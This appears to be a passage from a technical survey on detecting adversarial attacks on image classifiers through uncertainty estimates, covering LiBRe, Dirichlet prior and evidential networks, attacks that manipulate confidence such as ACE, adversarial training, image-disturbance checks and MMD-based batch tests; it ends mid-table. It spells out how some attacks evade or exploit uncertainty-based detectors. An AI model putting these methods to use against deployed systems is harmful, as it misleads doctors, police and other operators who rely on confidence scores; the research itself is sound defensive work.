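Ordinary training does not optimize a network's dropout uncertainty to rise on attacked images, so whether it rises depends on the attack. A designer can train the classifier to give perturbed images a high uncertainty score. One way is to train several versions of part of the network to disagree about such images. Another is to train a single network to output a distribution over possible predictions, which gives both an answer and a measure of how much evidence the network has for it.

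### Twenty versions of the last layers

In *LiBRe* (2021), Deng, Yang and colleagues started with a ResNet-50 classifier already trained on ImageNet. They made 20 copies of its last block of convolutional layers and kept a single copy of all the other layers. They trained the network for six more passes through the data, assigning each image at random to one of the 20 copies, so that the copies' weights gradually became different. In Bayesian terms, the copies are 20 plausible settings of that block's weights. Since the earlier layers run only once per image, the new network takes less than twice as long to run as the original.

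The score measures how much the copies' outputs differ before the network turns them into class probabilities. If copy t outputs the list of numbers z_t, and z̄ is the average of the T = 20 lists, the score is U(x) = Σ‖z_t − z̄‖² / (T − 1).

Random assignment alone does not make the copies disagree about attacked images, so the extra training also teaches them to disagree about noisy ones. The training program adds uniform random noise to each image, with a maximum size that varies between 8/255 and 32/255, and runs the noisy image through two of the copies. It rewards the network for a larger squared distance between the two outputs, up to a cap of 0.5, which Deng and colleagues chose because clean images usually scored below it. Noise takes almost no computation to generate, and a detector trained this way does not depend on examples of any particular attack.

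The table gives the AUROC on ImageNet for attacks with a budget of 16/255. Dropout here uses the same kind of score as LiBRe, and "density" is the kernel density score of Feinman and colleagues. DIM is an iterative attack that randomly resizes the image at each step so that the perturbed image transfers better to other models.

| Attack | Dropout | Density | LiBRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.607 | 0.639 | 1.000 |
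| BIM | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.984 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.980 | 0.999 | 0.985 |
| PGD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| DIM | 0.628 | 0.624 | 1.000 |
| PGD, transferred from another network | 0.660 | – | 1.000 |
| DIM, transferred from another network | 0.605 | – | 1.000 |

LiBRe did not reduce accuracy on clean images, which was 76.19%, compared with 76.13% for the original network. It also worked on other tasks. On three face-recognition networks, the AUROC was at least 0.998 for each of nine attacks, and accuracy stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the original. For a YOLOv5 network that finds objects in photographs, the AUROC was between 0.936 and 0.972, and mean average precision, the usual accuracy measure for that task, fell from 0.559 to 0.545.

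Dropout detected PGD perfectly, despite the failures that Feng and colleagues found, because its uncertainty score measured the variance of the network's features. When Deng and colleagues used the variance of the same network's class probabilities instead, the AUROC against PGD fell from 1.000 to 0.049, and LiBRe's own AUROC fell from 0.994 to 0.361. If the average prediction is confident, the probabilities can't vary much between copies of the network, but the features in earlier layers can still differ widely while leading to the same confident mistake. Deng and colleagues add that the final step from features to probabilities discards information that is irrelevant to the class but useful for judging uncertainty.

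Training on noise matters at least as much as the 20 copies. A simpler Bayesian network, built for comparison, had an AUROC of 0.029 against FGSM, which rose to 0.990 when its training also rewarded disagreement on noisy images. This makes LiBRe partly a detector of noise. Feinman and colleagues, and later Smith and Gal, counted noisy but unattacked images among those a detector should let through, but LiBRe is trained to give such images a high score. It might therefore flag a grainy photograph taken at night. The attacks in these tests were designed only to change the network's answer, averaged over the 20 copies, and not to lower U(x), although an attacker who has the weights can compute the gradient of U(x) as easily as that of the loss.

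### A distribution over predictions

A classifier with K classes normally outputs one list of probabilities, π = (π₁, …, π_K). A Dirichlet model outputs K positive numbers, α = (α₁, …, α_K), which define a probability density over all such lists:

p(π | α) = Γ(α₀) / (Γ(α₁) ⋯ Γ(α_K)) · π₁^(α₁−1) ⋯ π_K^(α_K−1)

Here α₀ is the sum of the αs, and Γ is the gamma function, a continuous version of the factorial that makes the density integrate to 1. The model's prediction is the mean of the distribution, which gives class c the probability α_c/α₀. α₀ determines how tightly the density concentrates around the mean. One can loosely read each α as the number of training examples that support that class, and α₀ as the total evidence.

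With three classes, α = (1, 1, 1) and α = (100, 100, 100) both have the mean (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so an ordinary classifier would give the same output in both cases.

| α | Sum α₀ | Mean | Standard deviation of π₁ | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 3 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.236 | 0.265 |
| (100, 100, 100) | 300 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.027 | 0.003 |
| (100, 1, 1) | 102 | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.014 | 0.008 |

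With α = (1, 1, 1), the density is flat, so every list of probabilities is equally plausible. This is desirable for an image unlike anything in the training set. By contrast, α = (100, 100, 100) represents strong evidence that the image is ambiguous. Mutual information also separates these two cases in a dropout network, but a Dirichlet model needs only one pass because its entropy and mutual information can be calculated directly from α.

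Prior networks and evidential networks both work this way, but they learn α differently. A prior network trains on both ordinary and unfamiliar images, and learns to output a flat distribution for the unfamiliar ones. An evidential network usually trains only on ordinary images. It outputs an amount of evidence e_c ≥ 0 for each class and sets α_c = e_c + 1, so zero evidence for every class gives the flat distribution.

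With the evidential form, an attack that makes the network confident in a wrong class also produces a large amount of evidence, which makes the attack harder to detect. Every α is at least 1, so the K − 1 classes other than the top one contribute at least K − 1 to the sum α₀. If the top class has mean probability p, α₀ must therefore be at least (K − 1)/(1 − p). With ten classes and p = 0.98, α₀ is at least 450. Prior networks allow values of α below 1, so this limit does not apply to them.

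α₀ is also hard to learn from training labels, because they give an image's class but not how much evidence the network should have for it. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) cites theoretical work showing that no loss function of the usual kind reliably rewards accurate values of α, although in practice the resulting uncertainties often rank images well.

### Prior networks trained on attacked images

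Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, trained a prior network to produce a sharp distribution around the right class for CIFAR-10 images and a flat one for images of other things from CIFAR-100. They trained another version to also produce a flat distribution for FGSM images generated during training. The detector's score was mutual information.

They measured the joint success rate, the share of attacks that both change the label and stay under the detector's threshold. They set the threshold where this rate equals the share of clean images that the detector flags, so a single number describes both kinds of error. Unaware BIM attacks and their momentum version had joint success rates above 90% against both an ordinary network and dropout, which means detection was far worse than guessing. The rate peaked at 80% against the basic prior network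 and, within a narrow range of budgets, at 15% against the version trained on FGSM images. This is a large improvement, but at that peak the detector also flagged 15% of clean images. Training on FGSM images barely reduced clean accuracy, with an error rate of 8.2% compared with 8.0% for the ordinary network.

The adaptive attack tries to swap the α of the top class with that of the runner-up. If a clean image gives (100, 3, 1), the attack searches for a perturbation that gives (3, 100, 1). This changes the label but leaves the sum, the entropy and the mutual information the same, so the detector can't use them to tell the two images apart. With perturbations of up to 40 (presumably out of 255) and up to 100 steps, the corresponding attack on an ordinary network reached the new label nearly every time. It succeeded only 45% of the time against the basic prior network and 40% against the version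 trained on FGSM images. The prior networks' AUROC fell by about 0.1. Attacks prepared on one copy of the network failed altogether on another.

Malinin and Gales concluded that attacks need not be a great security concern if the uncertainty measure is suitable, though they also asked for tests with stronger attacks. The attacks' low success rate is a reason to doubt this conclusion. At a budget of 8/255, attacks make Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network misclassify more than half of all CIFAR-10 images. A network trained only on one-step attacks, and only to be uncertain about them, is unlikely to resist attacks much better under a budget five times as large. The search probably got stuck, as Carlini and Wagner's first attack on dropout did before they found an objective easier to optimise.

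### Independent tests

Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, tested four kinds of Dirichlet model on the same attacks: a prior network; an evidential network (EvNet); PostNet, which estimates how common an image's features are in the training data; and DDNet, which learns to imitate an ensemble. The attacks used PGD and aimed only to change the predicted label. They measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, guessing scores 50 and the worst possible ranking scores about 31. The columns give the ℓ2 perturbation budget on CIFAR-10.

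| Model | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 63.4 | 42.1 | 32.9 | 31.2 |
| Prior network | 53.3 | 55.6 | 49.2 | 35.4 |
| DDNet | 55.8 | 57.3 | 38.7 | 31.4 |
| EvNet | 48.4 | 46.3 | 46.3 | 42.5 |

Larger perturbations were harder to detect, although Kopetzki and colleagues had expected them to be easier because they take the image further from the training data. At the largest perturbation budget, PostNet and DDNet gave nearly every attacked image a lower uncertainty than the clean ones, which is close to the worst possible ranking. Both models did better against FGSM, the same pattern as with dropout. Adding PGD images to the training set made the models' labels more robust but did not improve any model's detection of attacks.

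This prior network had not learned to give attacked images a flat distribution, so the result does not directly refute Malinin and Gales. It does show that a Dirichlet output is not enough by itself, and that any protection their second version had came from the FGSM images in its training. Feng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about Bayesian networks. Besides the failures in detecting attacked images, they found that fairly simple attacks also prevent Bayesian uncertainty from identifying pictures whose content differs from the training classes.

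### Attacks that leave the label alone

The attacks described so far aim for a wrong answer, and the uncertainty score is an obstacle to them. An attacker may also want to change the score itself. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of attack, both of which look for a perturbation δ within the budget that minimises γ·U(x + δ).

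- With γ = 1, an overconfidence attack lowers the uncertainty. If the classifier already gets an image wrong but would reject it as too uncertain, the attack gets the wrong answer accepted.
- With γ = −1, an underconfidence attack raises it. The system then rejects answers that were right, which floods the people who review rejected cases or leaves users without an answer.

Their example of underconfidence is a hospital program that outlines tumours and marks uncertain cases for a doctor to check. An attack would make the doctor check far more scans by hand. Their example of overconfidence is a program that counts people in a crowd for the police. If the count is much too low but the program reports no doubt about it, the police might trust it. A detector that flags uncertain images does flag those altered by an underconfidence attack, but the attacker wants them flagged.

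These attacks need smaller changes than ordinary ones because the image does not have to cross a decision boundary. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, combined both kinds in an attack called ACE, which works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the network's confidence in its current answer with respect to the pixels.
2. If the answer is right, move every pixel value by ε in the direction that lowers the confidence. If it is wrong, move every value in the direction that raises it.
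3. If the label has changed, halve ε and try again, up to 15 times.

Accuracy stays the same, so an operator who monitors only accuracy won't notice the attack. The attacker does need the correct labels, or another model that predicts them well.

They tested ACE on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. To measure the damage, they ranked the images by confidence, computed the error rate among the most confident 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%, and averaged these rates. With a useful score, the average is well below the network's overall error rate, which a random ranking would give. In the following results, the attacker prepared the images on other networks and used the target network only to check its labels. The perturbation budgets were about 1.3/255 and 13/255, but the actual changes were smaller.

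| Network and score | Overall error rate | No attack | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0, top probability | 22.3% | 6.9% | 18.5% | 30.1% |
| ResNet-50, top probability | 24.0% | 7.0% | 43.7% | 45.7% |
| Five ResNet-50s averaged | 22.4% | 6.4% | 27.9% | 38.1% |
| MobileNetV2, top probability | 28.2% | 9.0% | 23.7% | 31.8% |
| MobileNetV2, dropout with 30 passes | 28.2% | 9.5% | 21.3% | 27.5% |

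At the larger budget, the ranking was worse than random for every network except the one with dropout, where it was about random. With full access to EfficientNet-B0, a budget of 0.005 raised the average to 55.3%, and the network was wrong on almost all of the 20% of answers in which it was most confident. Galil and El-Yaniv also reported serious damage at budgets of 0.0005 and below. But 0.0005 is 0.13 of one pixel level, so saving the image in an ordinary format would normally round the change away.

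Ledda and colleagues tested only overconfidence attacks, on ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. Their best attack pushed the average prediction towards the class that already ranked highest, instead of minimising the variance directly. This made the predictions of all the random versions of the network agree. At a budget of 8/255, the attack reduced the variance to around 0.0001 for dropout and 0.000001 for an ensemble of five networks. The same attack worked on unfamiliar images. When they mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 from CIFAR-100 and attacked the CIFAR-100 images, the networks began to reject the familiar images first.

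Ledda and colleagues called the ensemble the least robust method they had tried, but Galil and El-Yaniv found that ensembles were more resilient than a single network, and that resilience grew with ensemble size. The results are compatible because the two studies used different baselines and measures. Ledda and colleagues compared the ensemble with dropout and measured how far the uncertainty could fall. Galil and El-Yaniv compared it with one network and measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

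DUQ did even worse in one respect, because an ordinary attack on the label also lowers its uncertainty with no extra effort. DUQ stores a central point for each class and uses the distance to the nearest one as the uncertainty. The attack pulls the image towards the central point of the wrong class, which reduces that distance.

Underconfidence attacks received less attention until recently. In *Improving Vision Model Robustness against Misclassification and Uncertainty Attacks*, Martínez-Martínez, Holodnak and colleagues (2026) introduced two that leave the predicted class unchanged. One makes the network uncertain between two classes, and the other, ConfSmooth, spreads the probability over all classes. They tested six network designs on seven datasets, including ImageNet, radar images and medical scans. Their attack outperformed the best earlier one in 14 of the 15 combinations they tried.

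Defending against both kinds at once is difficult. Kopetzki and colleagues used randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of an image and guarantees that no perturbation below a certain size can change the outcome. They applied it to the decision whether an image belongs with the training data (CIFAR-10) or is unfamiliar (photographs of house numbers). At the lowest noise level, the prior network's decision was correct and guaranteed for 83.2% of the familiar images but only 3.7% of the unfamiliar ones. For PostNet, the figures were 23.6% and 99.3%. Adversarial training improved the models' results on one group of images but worsened them on the other, and no model did well on both.

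### Does adversarial training steady the score?

Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its label under attack, and it may also make the network's uncertainty estimates more stable. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) give a two-class argument for this in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*.

Suppose that images like x belong to class A with probability z, and that the network gives A the probability a. Ordinary training minimises the average loss −z·log a − (1 − z)·log(1 − a), which is smallest when a = z. In adversarial training, an attacker can lower the probability of whichever class is right by some amount β, so the loss becomes −z·log(a − β) − (1 − z)·log(1 − a − β). This is smallest when a = z − β(2z − 1), which is closer to one half than z is. If z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the network gives A a probability of 0.74 instead of 0.9, and the entropy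 of its prediction rises from 0.33 to 0.57.

An overconfidence attack on such a network is harder because it starts from a higher entropy and must lower it further. An underconfidence attack is also harder because, with two classes, entropy is greatest on the decision boundary, which adversarial training makes harder to reach. Ledda and colleagues treat β as fixed and assume that training reaches a perfect balance between attacker and network. They present the argument as a guide rather than a proof about real networks.

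They tested 23 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public collection of such models with standard robustness measurements. They attacked 8,000 images to raise and lower the entropy, and measured the gap between the highest and lowest values they could reach for each image. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the average gap ranged from 0.335 to 0.920, out of a possible 2.30 for ten classes. This range excludes one lower figure, which they treat as unreliable because that model's design obstructs gradient attacks. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, the average gap ranged from 1.348 to 2.272, out of a possible 6.91. Models whose labels were harder to change tended to have smaller gaps, but the correlation was slight. The model with the largest gap on CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of 63.9%, higher than several models with much smaller gaps.

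The ranking contains no network trained without adversarial examples, so it cannot show how much of the steadiness comes from adversarial training. A network could also achieve a gap of zero by giving every image the same entropy, but that entropy would be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The model with the smallest reliable gap, a ResNet-18, partly resembles such a network. Its accuracy on clean images was 85.7%, but its confidence was on average 39 percentage points lower than its accuracy.

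Ledda and colleagues tested whether entropy could still distinguish unfamiliar images after an attack lowered their uncertainty with a budget of 8/255. The images came from CIFAR-100 classes that the CIFAR-10 models had not seen. The AUROC fell from between 0.82 and 0.84 to between 0.64 and 0.68 for five of the six models, and from 0.840 to 0.348 for the sixth. Galil and El-Yaniv also tried ACE on an adversarially trained network and found no significant protection. Adversarial training therefore seems to limit how far an attacker can move the score, but small movements can be enough to spoil a ranking if right and wrong answers already have similar scores.

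Adversarial training can greatly reduce clean accuracy. On ImageNet, the ordinary ResNet-50 in Galil and El-Yaniv's tests had 76.0% accuracy, while the three adversarially trained ones in the RobustBench sample had between 55.6% and 64.0%. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary ResNet-18 has about 95%, while the adversarially trained ones had between 80.2% and 85.7%. Larger networks trained with extra synthetic images recover most of this loss. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the sample had 93.3% clean accuracy, and its average gap in entropy was fairly small, at 0.368.

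### Training against both kinds of attack

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues disagree that ordinary adversarial training is enough, because they found that adversarially trained models remain vulnerable to underconfidence attacks. Their alternative, Underconfidence Adversarial Training, trains the model on their own attacks instead of attacks on the label. On CIFAR-10, it gave the best protection against all the underconfidence attacks they tried. It also protected against attacks on the label at least as well as standard adversarial training, with half as many gradient steps. The protection against label attacks makes some sense, since making an image hard to push towards the decision boundary also makes its label hard to change.

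Sournac and colleagues studied the other danger, confident mistakes. They retrained several well-known forms of adversarial training under the same conditions and found that higher robust accuracy often came with a worse uncertainty ranking. Their own method, Evidential Adversarial Training (EV-AT), combines adversarial training with an evidential network. For each training image, it searches for the perturbation that most changes log α, whether or not the label changes, then trains the network to classify the clean image correctly and to keep log α nearly the same on the perturbed one.

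They align the logarithms of the αs because this limits changes in both the prediction and the evidence. If no log α moves by more than ρ, then each α changes by a factor of at most e^ρ, as does the sum of the αs, and each mean probability changes by a factor of at most e^(2ρ). For ρ = 0.1, these factors are 1.11 and 1.22. Aligning the αs themselves instead lowered the average of clean and robust accuracy from 71.5% to 67.3%, and aligning only the mean probabilities lowered it to 64.6%.

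Their main measure of the ranking, AUGRC, is the share of all images that the system both accepts and gets wrong, averaged over all possible acceptance rates. Lower is better, but AUGRC also falls when accuracy improves, even if the ranking stays the same. If a network's error rate is e, a perfect ranking still gives e²/2, because the system must accept the errors as the acceptance rate approaches 100%. The last column of the table gives this minimum for each method, for a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 attacked with a budget of 8/255. TRADES and IKL-AT are forms of adversarial training that train the network to make similar predictions for clean and attacked versions of an image.

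| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | AUGRC under AutoAttack | Minimum AUGRC at that accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 85.1% | 51.6% | 12.3% | 11.7% |
| TRADES | 84.5% | 52.9% | 12.8% | 11.1% |
| IKL-AT | 85.0% | 56.2% | 11.3% | 9.6% |
| EV-AT | 88.2% | 55.4% | 10.7% | 10.0% |

TRADES shows the problem that Sournac and colleagues describe. It classified more attacked images correctly than standard adversarial training, but the system would accept more mistakes. EV-AT had the lowest AUGRC. Measured against the minimum, its ranking was only about as good as that of standard adversarial training, so its advantage over that method comes from accuracy. It did better than IKL-AT because of its ranking, while accuracy and ranking contributed about equally to its advantage over TRADES.

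EV-AT's clean accuracy is 88.2%, about three points higher than that of the other methods in the table but about seven points lower than that of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Part of the gain depends on a separate technique that also perturbs the network's weights during training. The average of clean and robust accuracy fell from 71.5% to 68.5% without this technique and with a different form of data augmentation.

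AutoAttack is designed only to change the label, not to get the mistake accepted, so these figures describe an attacker who does not know about the rejection rule. Even against this attack, the other methods made many confident mistakes. With one form of data augmentation, three of the strongest earlier methods could accept only 18% to 26% of the attacked images while keeping the error rate among accepted answers at or below 5%.

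## Uncertainty from disturbing an image or testing a batch

Some detectors disturb the image, which is useful when an operator can't or won't retrain the classifier to give better uncertainty estimates. They cover part of the image, blur it or add noise, and measure how much the classifier's output or features change. This should work if a photograph of a cat contains many signs of a cat, most of which survive a small disturbance, while an attack depends on a precise pattern of pixel changes that the disturbance may break.

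### Covering parts of the image

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, slide a dark square across the image from left to right and top to bottom. At each of the n positions i, the classifier gives class probabilities pᵢⱼ, and the detector computes their entropy. The score is the average over all positions:

H = (1/n)·Σᵢ [−Σⱼ pᵢⱼ·log₂ pᵢⱼ]

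The detector flags the image if H exceeds a threshold, which is 0.1 by default. With ten classes, H can reach log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, so this threshold is strict. A classifier that gives one class a probability of 0.99 and splits the rest evenly among the other nine has an entropy of 0.11 bits. An image also reaches the threshold if a tenth of the positions leave the classifier evenly split between two classes and the others have no effect.

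This score is the expected entropy used with dropout, but averaged over mask positions instead of random passes. It therefore stays low when the model confidently predicts different labels under different masks, although Li and colleagues describe it as capturing changes of label.

The tests used CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 with 96% accuracy. The table gives results for a 7 × 7 mask and equal numbers of clean and attacked images. The false positive rates are calculated from the reported detection accuracy and true positive rates. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, Pixle rearranges pixels, and APGD is the self-adjusting version of PGD from AutoAttack.

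| Attack | True positive rate | False positive rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 97% | 5% | 96.0% |
| DeepFool | 95% | 15% | 90.0% |
| Pixle | 96% | 18% | 89.0% |
| FGSM | 93% | 22% | 85.5% |
| PGD | 75% | 23% | 76.0% |
| APGD | 82% | 32% | 75.0% |
| One Pixel | 77% | 30% | 73.5% |
| BIM | 81% | 56% | 62.5% |

The pattern resembles that of dropout. DeepFool stops close to the boundary, and the detector catches it well. BIM and PGD push images further past the boundary, and those images had entropies much like those of clean ones. The figures are higher than an operator should expect in practice, because each row uses the threshold that worked best for that attack, and an operator does not know which attack is coming. At the default threshold, the detector was correct over 75% of the time for most attacks and over 60% of the time for BIM.

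The score also needs an accurate classifier. With a ResNet-18 that was 80.8% accurate, only 52% to 78% of decisions were correct, because a weaker classifier is less sure about clean images too.

Li and colleagues report that their method tells clean images from PGD-attacked ones with 76% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. They compare this with about 47% for adversarial training, but the two figures aren't comparable, because the 47% is the share of attacked images that a retrained network classified correctly, where guessing among ten classes would give 10%.

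### Random noise and false stability

Small random noise can have the opposite effect. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, measured how far noise moves an image's CLIP embedding. Their drift score is

τ = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

where f is the image encoder and n is noise that changes each pixel value by a random amount up to a set limit. They averaged τ over 100 images from each of 16 datasets, both clean and after PGD attacks with a budget of 1/255. When the noise was at most 1/255 or 4/255, the attacked images drifted unusually little, less than the clean ones. Xing and colleagues call this "false stability". Under stronger noise, the drift of the attacked images rose disproportionately, while that of the clean ones grew steadily. An earlier paper by Boxi Wu and colleagues, from 2021, had found attacked images more sensitive to small noise than clean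 ones, but its defence worked on adversarially trained classifiers.

Xing and colleagues explain false stability with a linear approximation, but their argument is incomplete. For small noise, f(x + n) − f(x) is roughly J·n, where the matrix J holds the rate at which each number in the embedding changes with each pixel value. They argue that PGD follows the direction in which the encoder responds most strongly, and that random noise has only a tiny component in that direction. However, random noise has a tiny component in any single direction, and this is also true for clean images. For noise spread evenly between −a and a, the average of ‖J·n‖² is a²/3 times the sum of the squared entries of J. Low drift therefore means that these entries are smaller overall, so the encoder is flatter around the attacked image. An attack that increases the loss until it levels off might well end at such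 a point, though the approximation does not prove it.

They use τ to decide which images to repair. If noise of up to 4/255 gives a τ below 0.2, the program adds a perturbation that pushes the embedding away from its current position. They report accuracy after repair but not detection rates. Even so, the results show that a single threshold works poorly across different kinds of image.

| Dataset | Attacked images, threshold 0.2 | Attacked images, threshold 0.4 | Clean images, random noise only | Clean images, threshold 0.2 |
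|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 28.8% | 52.4% | 81.2% | 81.2% |
| Food101 | 57.8% | 59.0% | 83.4% | 82.2% |
| ImageNet | 38.4% | 40.9% | 59.3% | 49.4% |

On CIFAR-10, a threshold of 0.2 seems to trigger almost no repairs of clean images, but it misses many attacked images that the program could repair at a higher threshold. On ImageNet, the same threshold triggers so many needless repairs that clean accuracy falls by ten points. The threshold also depends on the encoder. Adversarial fine-tuning reduced CLIP's drift by orders of magnitude, so Xing and colleagues computed τ with the original encoder even when they defended a fine-tuned one. They describe an adaptive attack that takes the repair into account, but give no results for it.

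### Filtering out fine detail

Random noise leaves the attacker's perturbation in place, whereas blurring can remove it. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, pass the image through a low-pass filter G, which keeps broad shapes and weakens fine detail. They then compare the two CLIP embeddings:

C(x) = cos(f(x), f(G(x)))

The method flags an image as attacked if C(x) is below 0.85. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the similarity stayed high for clean images but fell sharply for those attacked with PGD or AutoAttack, even at a perturbation budget of 1/255. Images with ordinary Gaussian noise were almost as stable as clean ones. This is an advantage over LiBRe, which is trained to give noisy images a high uncertainty score.

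The method works because attacks mostly alter fine detail. For four CLIP encoders, 89% to 95% of the loss gradient's energy lay in the middle and high frequencies, so an attack that follows the gradient puts most of its perturbation there. When Nie and colleagues confined attacks to low frequencies, the attacks needed a perturbation budget of 16/255 to do as much damage as high-frequency attacks did with 2/255, and they left visible waves in the image.

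Against PGD at 1/255, the AUROC was above 0.95 on each of 15 datasets and mostly between 0.98 and 0.99. The check is fast, adding about 0.8 milliseconds to the 3.4 that CLIP needs for a clean image. However, the PGD objective in these tests did not include keeping C(x) high. Nie and colleagues argue from a linear approximation that keeping the original and filtered embeddings similar conflicts with the attack's objective. This suggests that evading the check would weaken the attack, but it doesn't show by how much.

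An attacker can also perturb an image without adding fine detail. The complete defence, which repairs the images it flags, reached only 3.7% accuracy against an attack that shifted colours across the whole picture, compared with 57.3% against one that pasted a small patch into a corner. A colour shift survives blurring, so the blurred copy is misleading too.

### When attacked images are less stable, and when more

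The linear model used earlier to explain attacks also explains much of this disagreement. If all n weights have the same size, an attack that uses its full budget changes the total √n times as much as random noise of the same size typically does. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph, √n is about 388.

If the attack uses half its budget to reach the decision boundary, the other half moves the image past it by about 194 times the typical effect of the noise, so the noise will almost never bring the image back. But if the attack stops exactly at the boundary, the same noise reverses the label about half the time.

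A mask also removes little of the attack. A 7 × 7 square covers 49 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, so it removes about 5% of a perturbation spread evenly over the image. Low-pass filtering removes much more of a typical perturbation, which can reverse the attack even if the image is far past the decision boundary.

An attacked image should therefore be less stable than a clean one if the attack stopped near the boundary or if the disturbance removes the perturbation. It can be equally or more stable if the attack went far past the boundary and the disturbance is small and random. Real networks are not linear, so strong noise may still push an image out of a region when weak noise does not. This would fit the faster rise in drift that Xing and colleagues observed.

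A threshold on one side of the stability score works only if attacked images always differ from clean ones in the same direction. A detector that flags unstable images misses attacks that push an image far past the decision boundary, while one that flags unusually stable images misses attacks that stop just past it. A detector could flag both extremes, but an attacker could then aim for the range between them, where most clean images lie. The Carlini-Wagner attack already has a setting, κ, that controls how far the image is pushed into the wrong class.

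### Testing a whole batch

A detector that compares groups of images does not have to assume a direction. The operator keeps a reference set X of clean images, drawn from a distribution P, and collects a batch Y of recent queries, drawn from a distribution Q. A two-sample test then checks whether X and Y provide evidence against the hypothesis that P = Q.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a common measure of the difference. It needs a kernel, a function k(u, v) that gives the similarity of two images' features. A Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖u − v‖²/b²), is 1 for identical features and close to 0 for distant ones. MMD adds the average similarity within the clean images to the average similarity within the queries, and subtracts twice the average similarity across the two groups:

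MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2·E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are independent clean images, and y and y′ are independent queries. If the three averages are 0.60, 0.70 and 0.60, MMD² is 0.60 + 0.70 − 1.20 = 0.10. With a Gaussian kernel, the true value is 0 only if the features have the same distribution in both groups. The operator needs a threshold because samples vary, so even two clean groups rarely give exactly 0.

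A permutation test finds one without any examples of attacks:

1. Compute the statistic for X and Y.
2. Pool all the images, shuffle them, and split them into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Compute the statistic again for the shuffled groups.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 R times, and count how often the shuffled statistic is at least as large as the original. Call this number b.
5. Flag the batch if (1 + b)/(R + 1) is at most α, the false-alarm rate that the operator accepts.

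With R = 100 and α = 0.05, the test flags the batch only if at most four shuffles give a statistic that matches or exceeds the original. If the queries are clean, the labels "reference" and "query" are arbitrary, and the original statistic is equally likely to have any rank among the 101 values. The chance that it ranks in the top five is 5/101, just under 5%, and ties can only lower it. The same reasoning works for other statistics and any number of shuffles, but it requires a reference set that represents the clean images the system receives.

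### USAD

In *USAD* (ICML 2026), Zhou, Tian and colleagues try to make such tests work with fewer images. In one experiment, an MMD test on the classifier's features caught 91% of attacked batches of 100 images but only 59% of batches of 20. They attribute the drop to what MMD measures and propose two statistics that target uncertainty. Both use features from the classifier's second-to-last layer.

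Variance discrepancy (VD) compares how spread out the two groups are. The spread of the clean images is V_P = E[k(x, x)] − E[k(x, x′)], the average similarity of an image to itself minus the average similarity of two different images. V_Q is the same quantity for the queries, and VD = (V_P − V_Q)². With a Gaussian kernel, an image's similarity to itself is always 1, so the averages in the example above give spreads of 0.40 and 0.30 and a VD of 0.01. Because the difference is squared, VD grows whether attacked images are more or less spread out than clean ones.

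When MMD and VD use the same Gaussian kernel, an MMD of 0 means the distributions are equal, so VD is 0 too. Zhou and colleagues' statement that attacks can change the spread without necessarily shifting what MMD measures therefore cannot be strictly true. VD's advantage must come from small samples, where it can detect one useful difference with fewer images.

Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD) compares how features respond to noise. For each image, the program makes 200 copies with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1/255 and extracts their features f(x + δₖ). It then computes their covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and which ones vary together:

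Σₓ = (1/(K − 1))·Σₖ (f(x + δₖ) − f̄)(f(x + δₖ) − f̄)ᵀ

K is the number of copies and f̄ is their average. PCD applies the MMD formula to these matrices instead of the features. Zhou and colleagues expect attacked images to be less stable under noise, whereas Xing and colleagues found them more stable in CLIP. PCD measures a difference in either direction, so it could also detect this false stability.

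USAD combines the two statistics in a vector T = (VD, PCD) and computes Tᵀ·S⁻¹·T. S is the covariance matrix of VD and PCD when both groups are clean, estimated from repeated samples of clean images. Multiplying by S⁻¹ puts both statistics on a common scale and avoids counting the same evidence twice. If VD and PCD were uncorrelated, the result would be VD²/var(VD) + PCD²/var(PCD). A permutation test sets the threshold, with S held fixed. Zhou and colleagues prove that the chance of flagging a clean batch is at most α if S comes from images outside the two groups being tested. They also prove that the detection rate approaches 1 as both groups grow, provided that the attack changes the spread or the response to noise.

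### How much the batch test catches

The standard measure is test power, the share of attacked batches that the test flags. Zhou and colleagues set α at 0.05 and averaged over 1,000 repetitions. The following results are for AutoAttack on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with batches of 50 attacked images. SAMMD is an earlier test that applies MMD to the classifier's features.

| ℓ∞ budget | SAMMD | PCD | VD | USAD |
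|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.160 | 0.222 | 0.261 | 0.298 |
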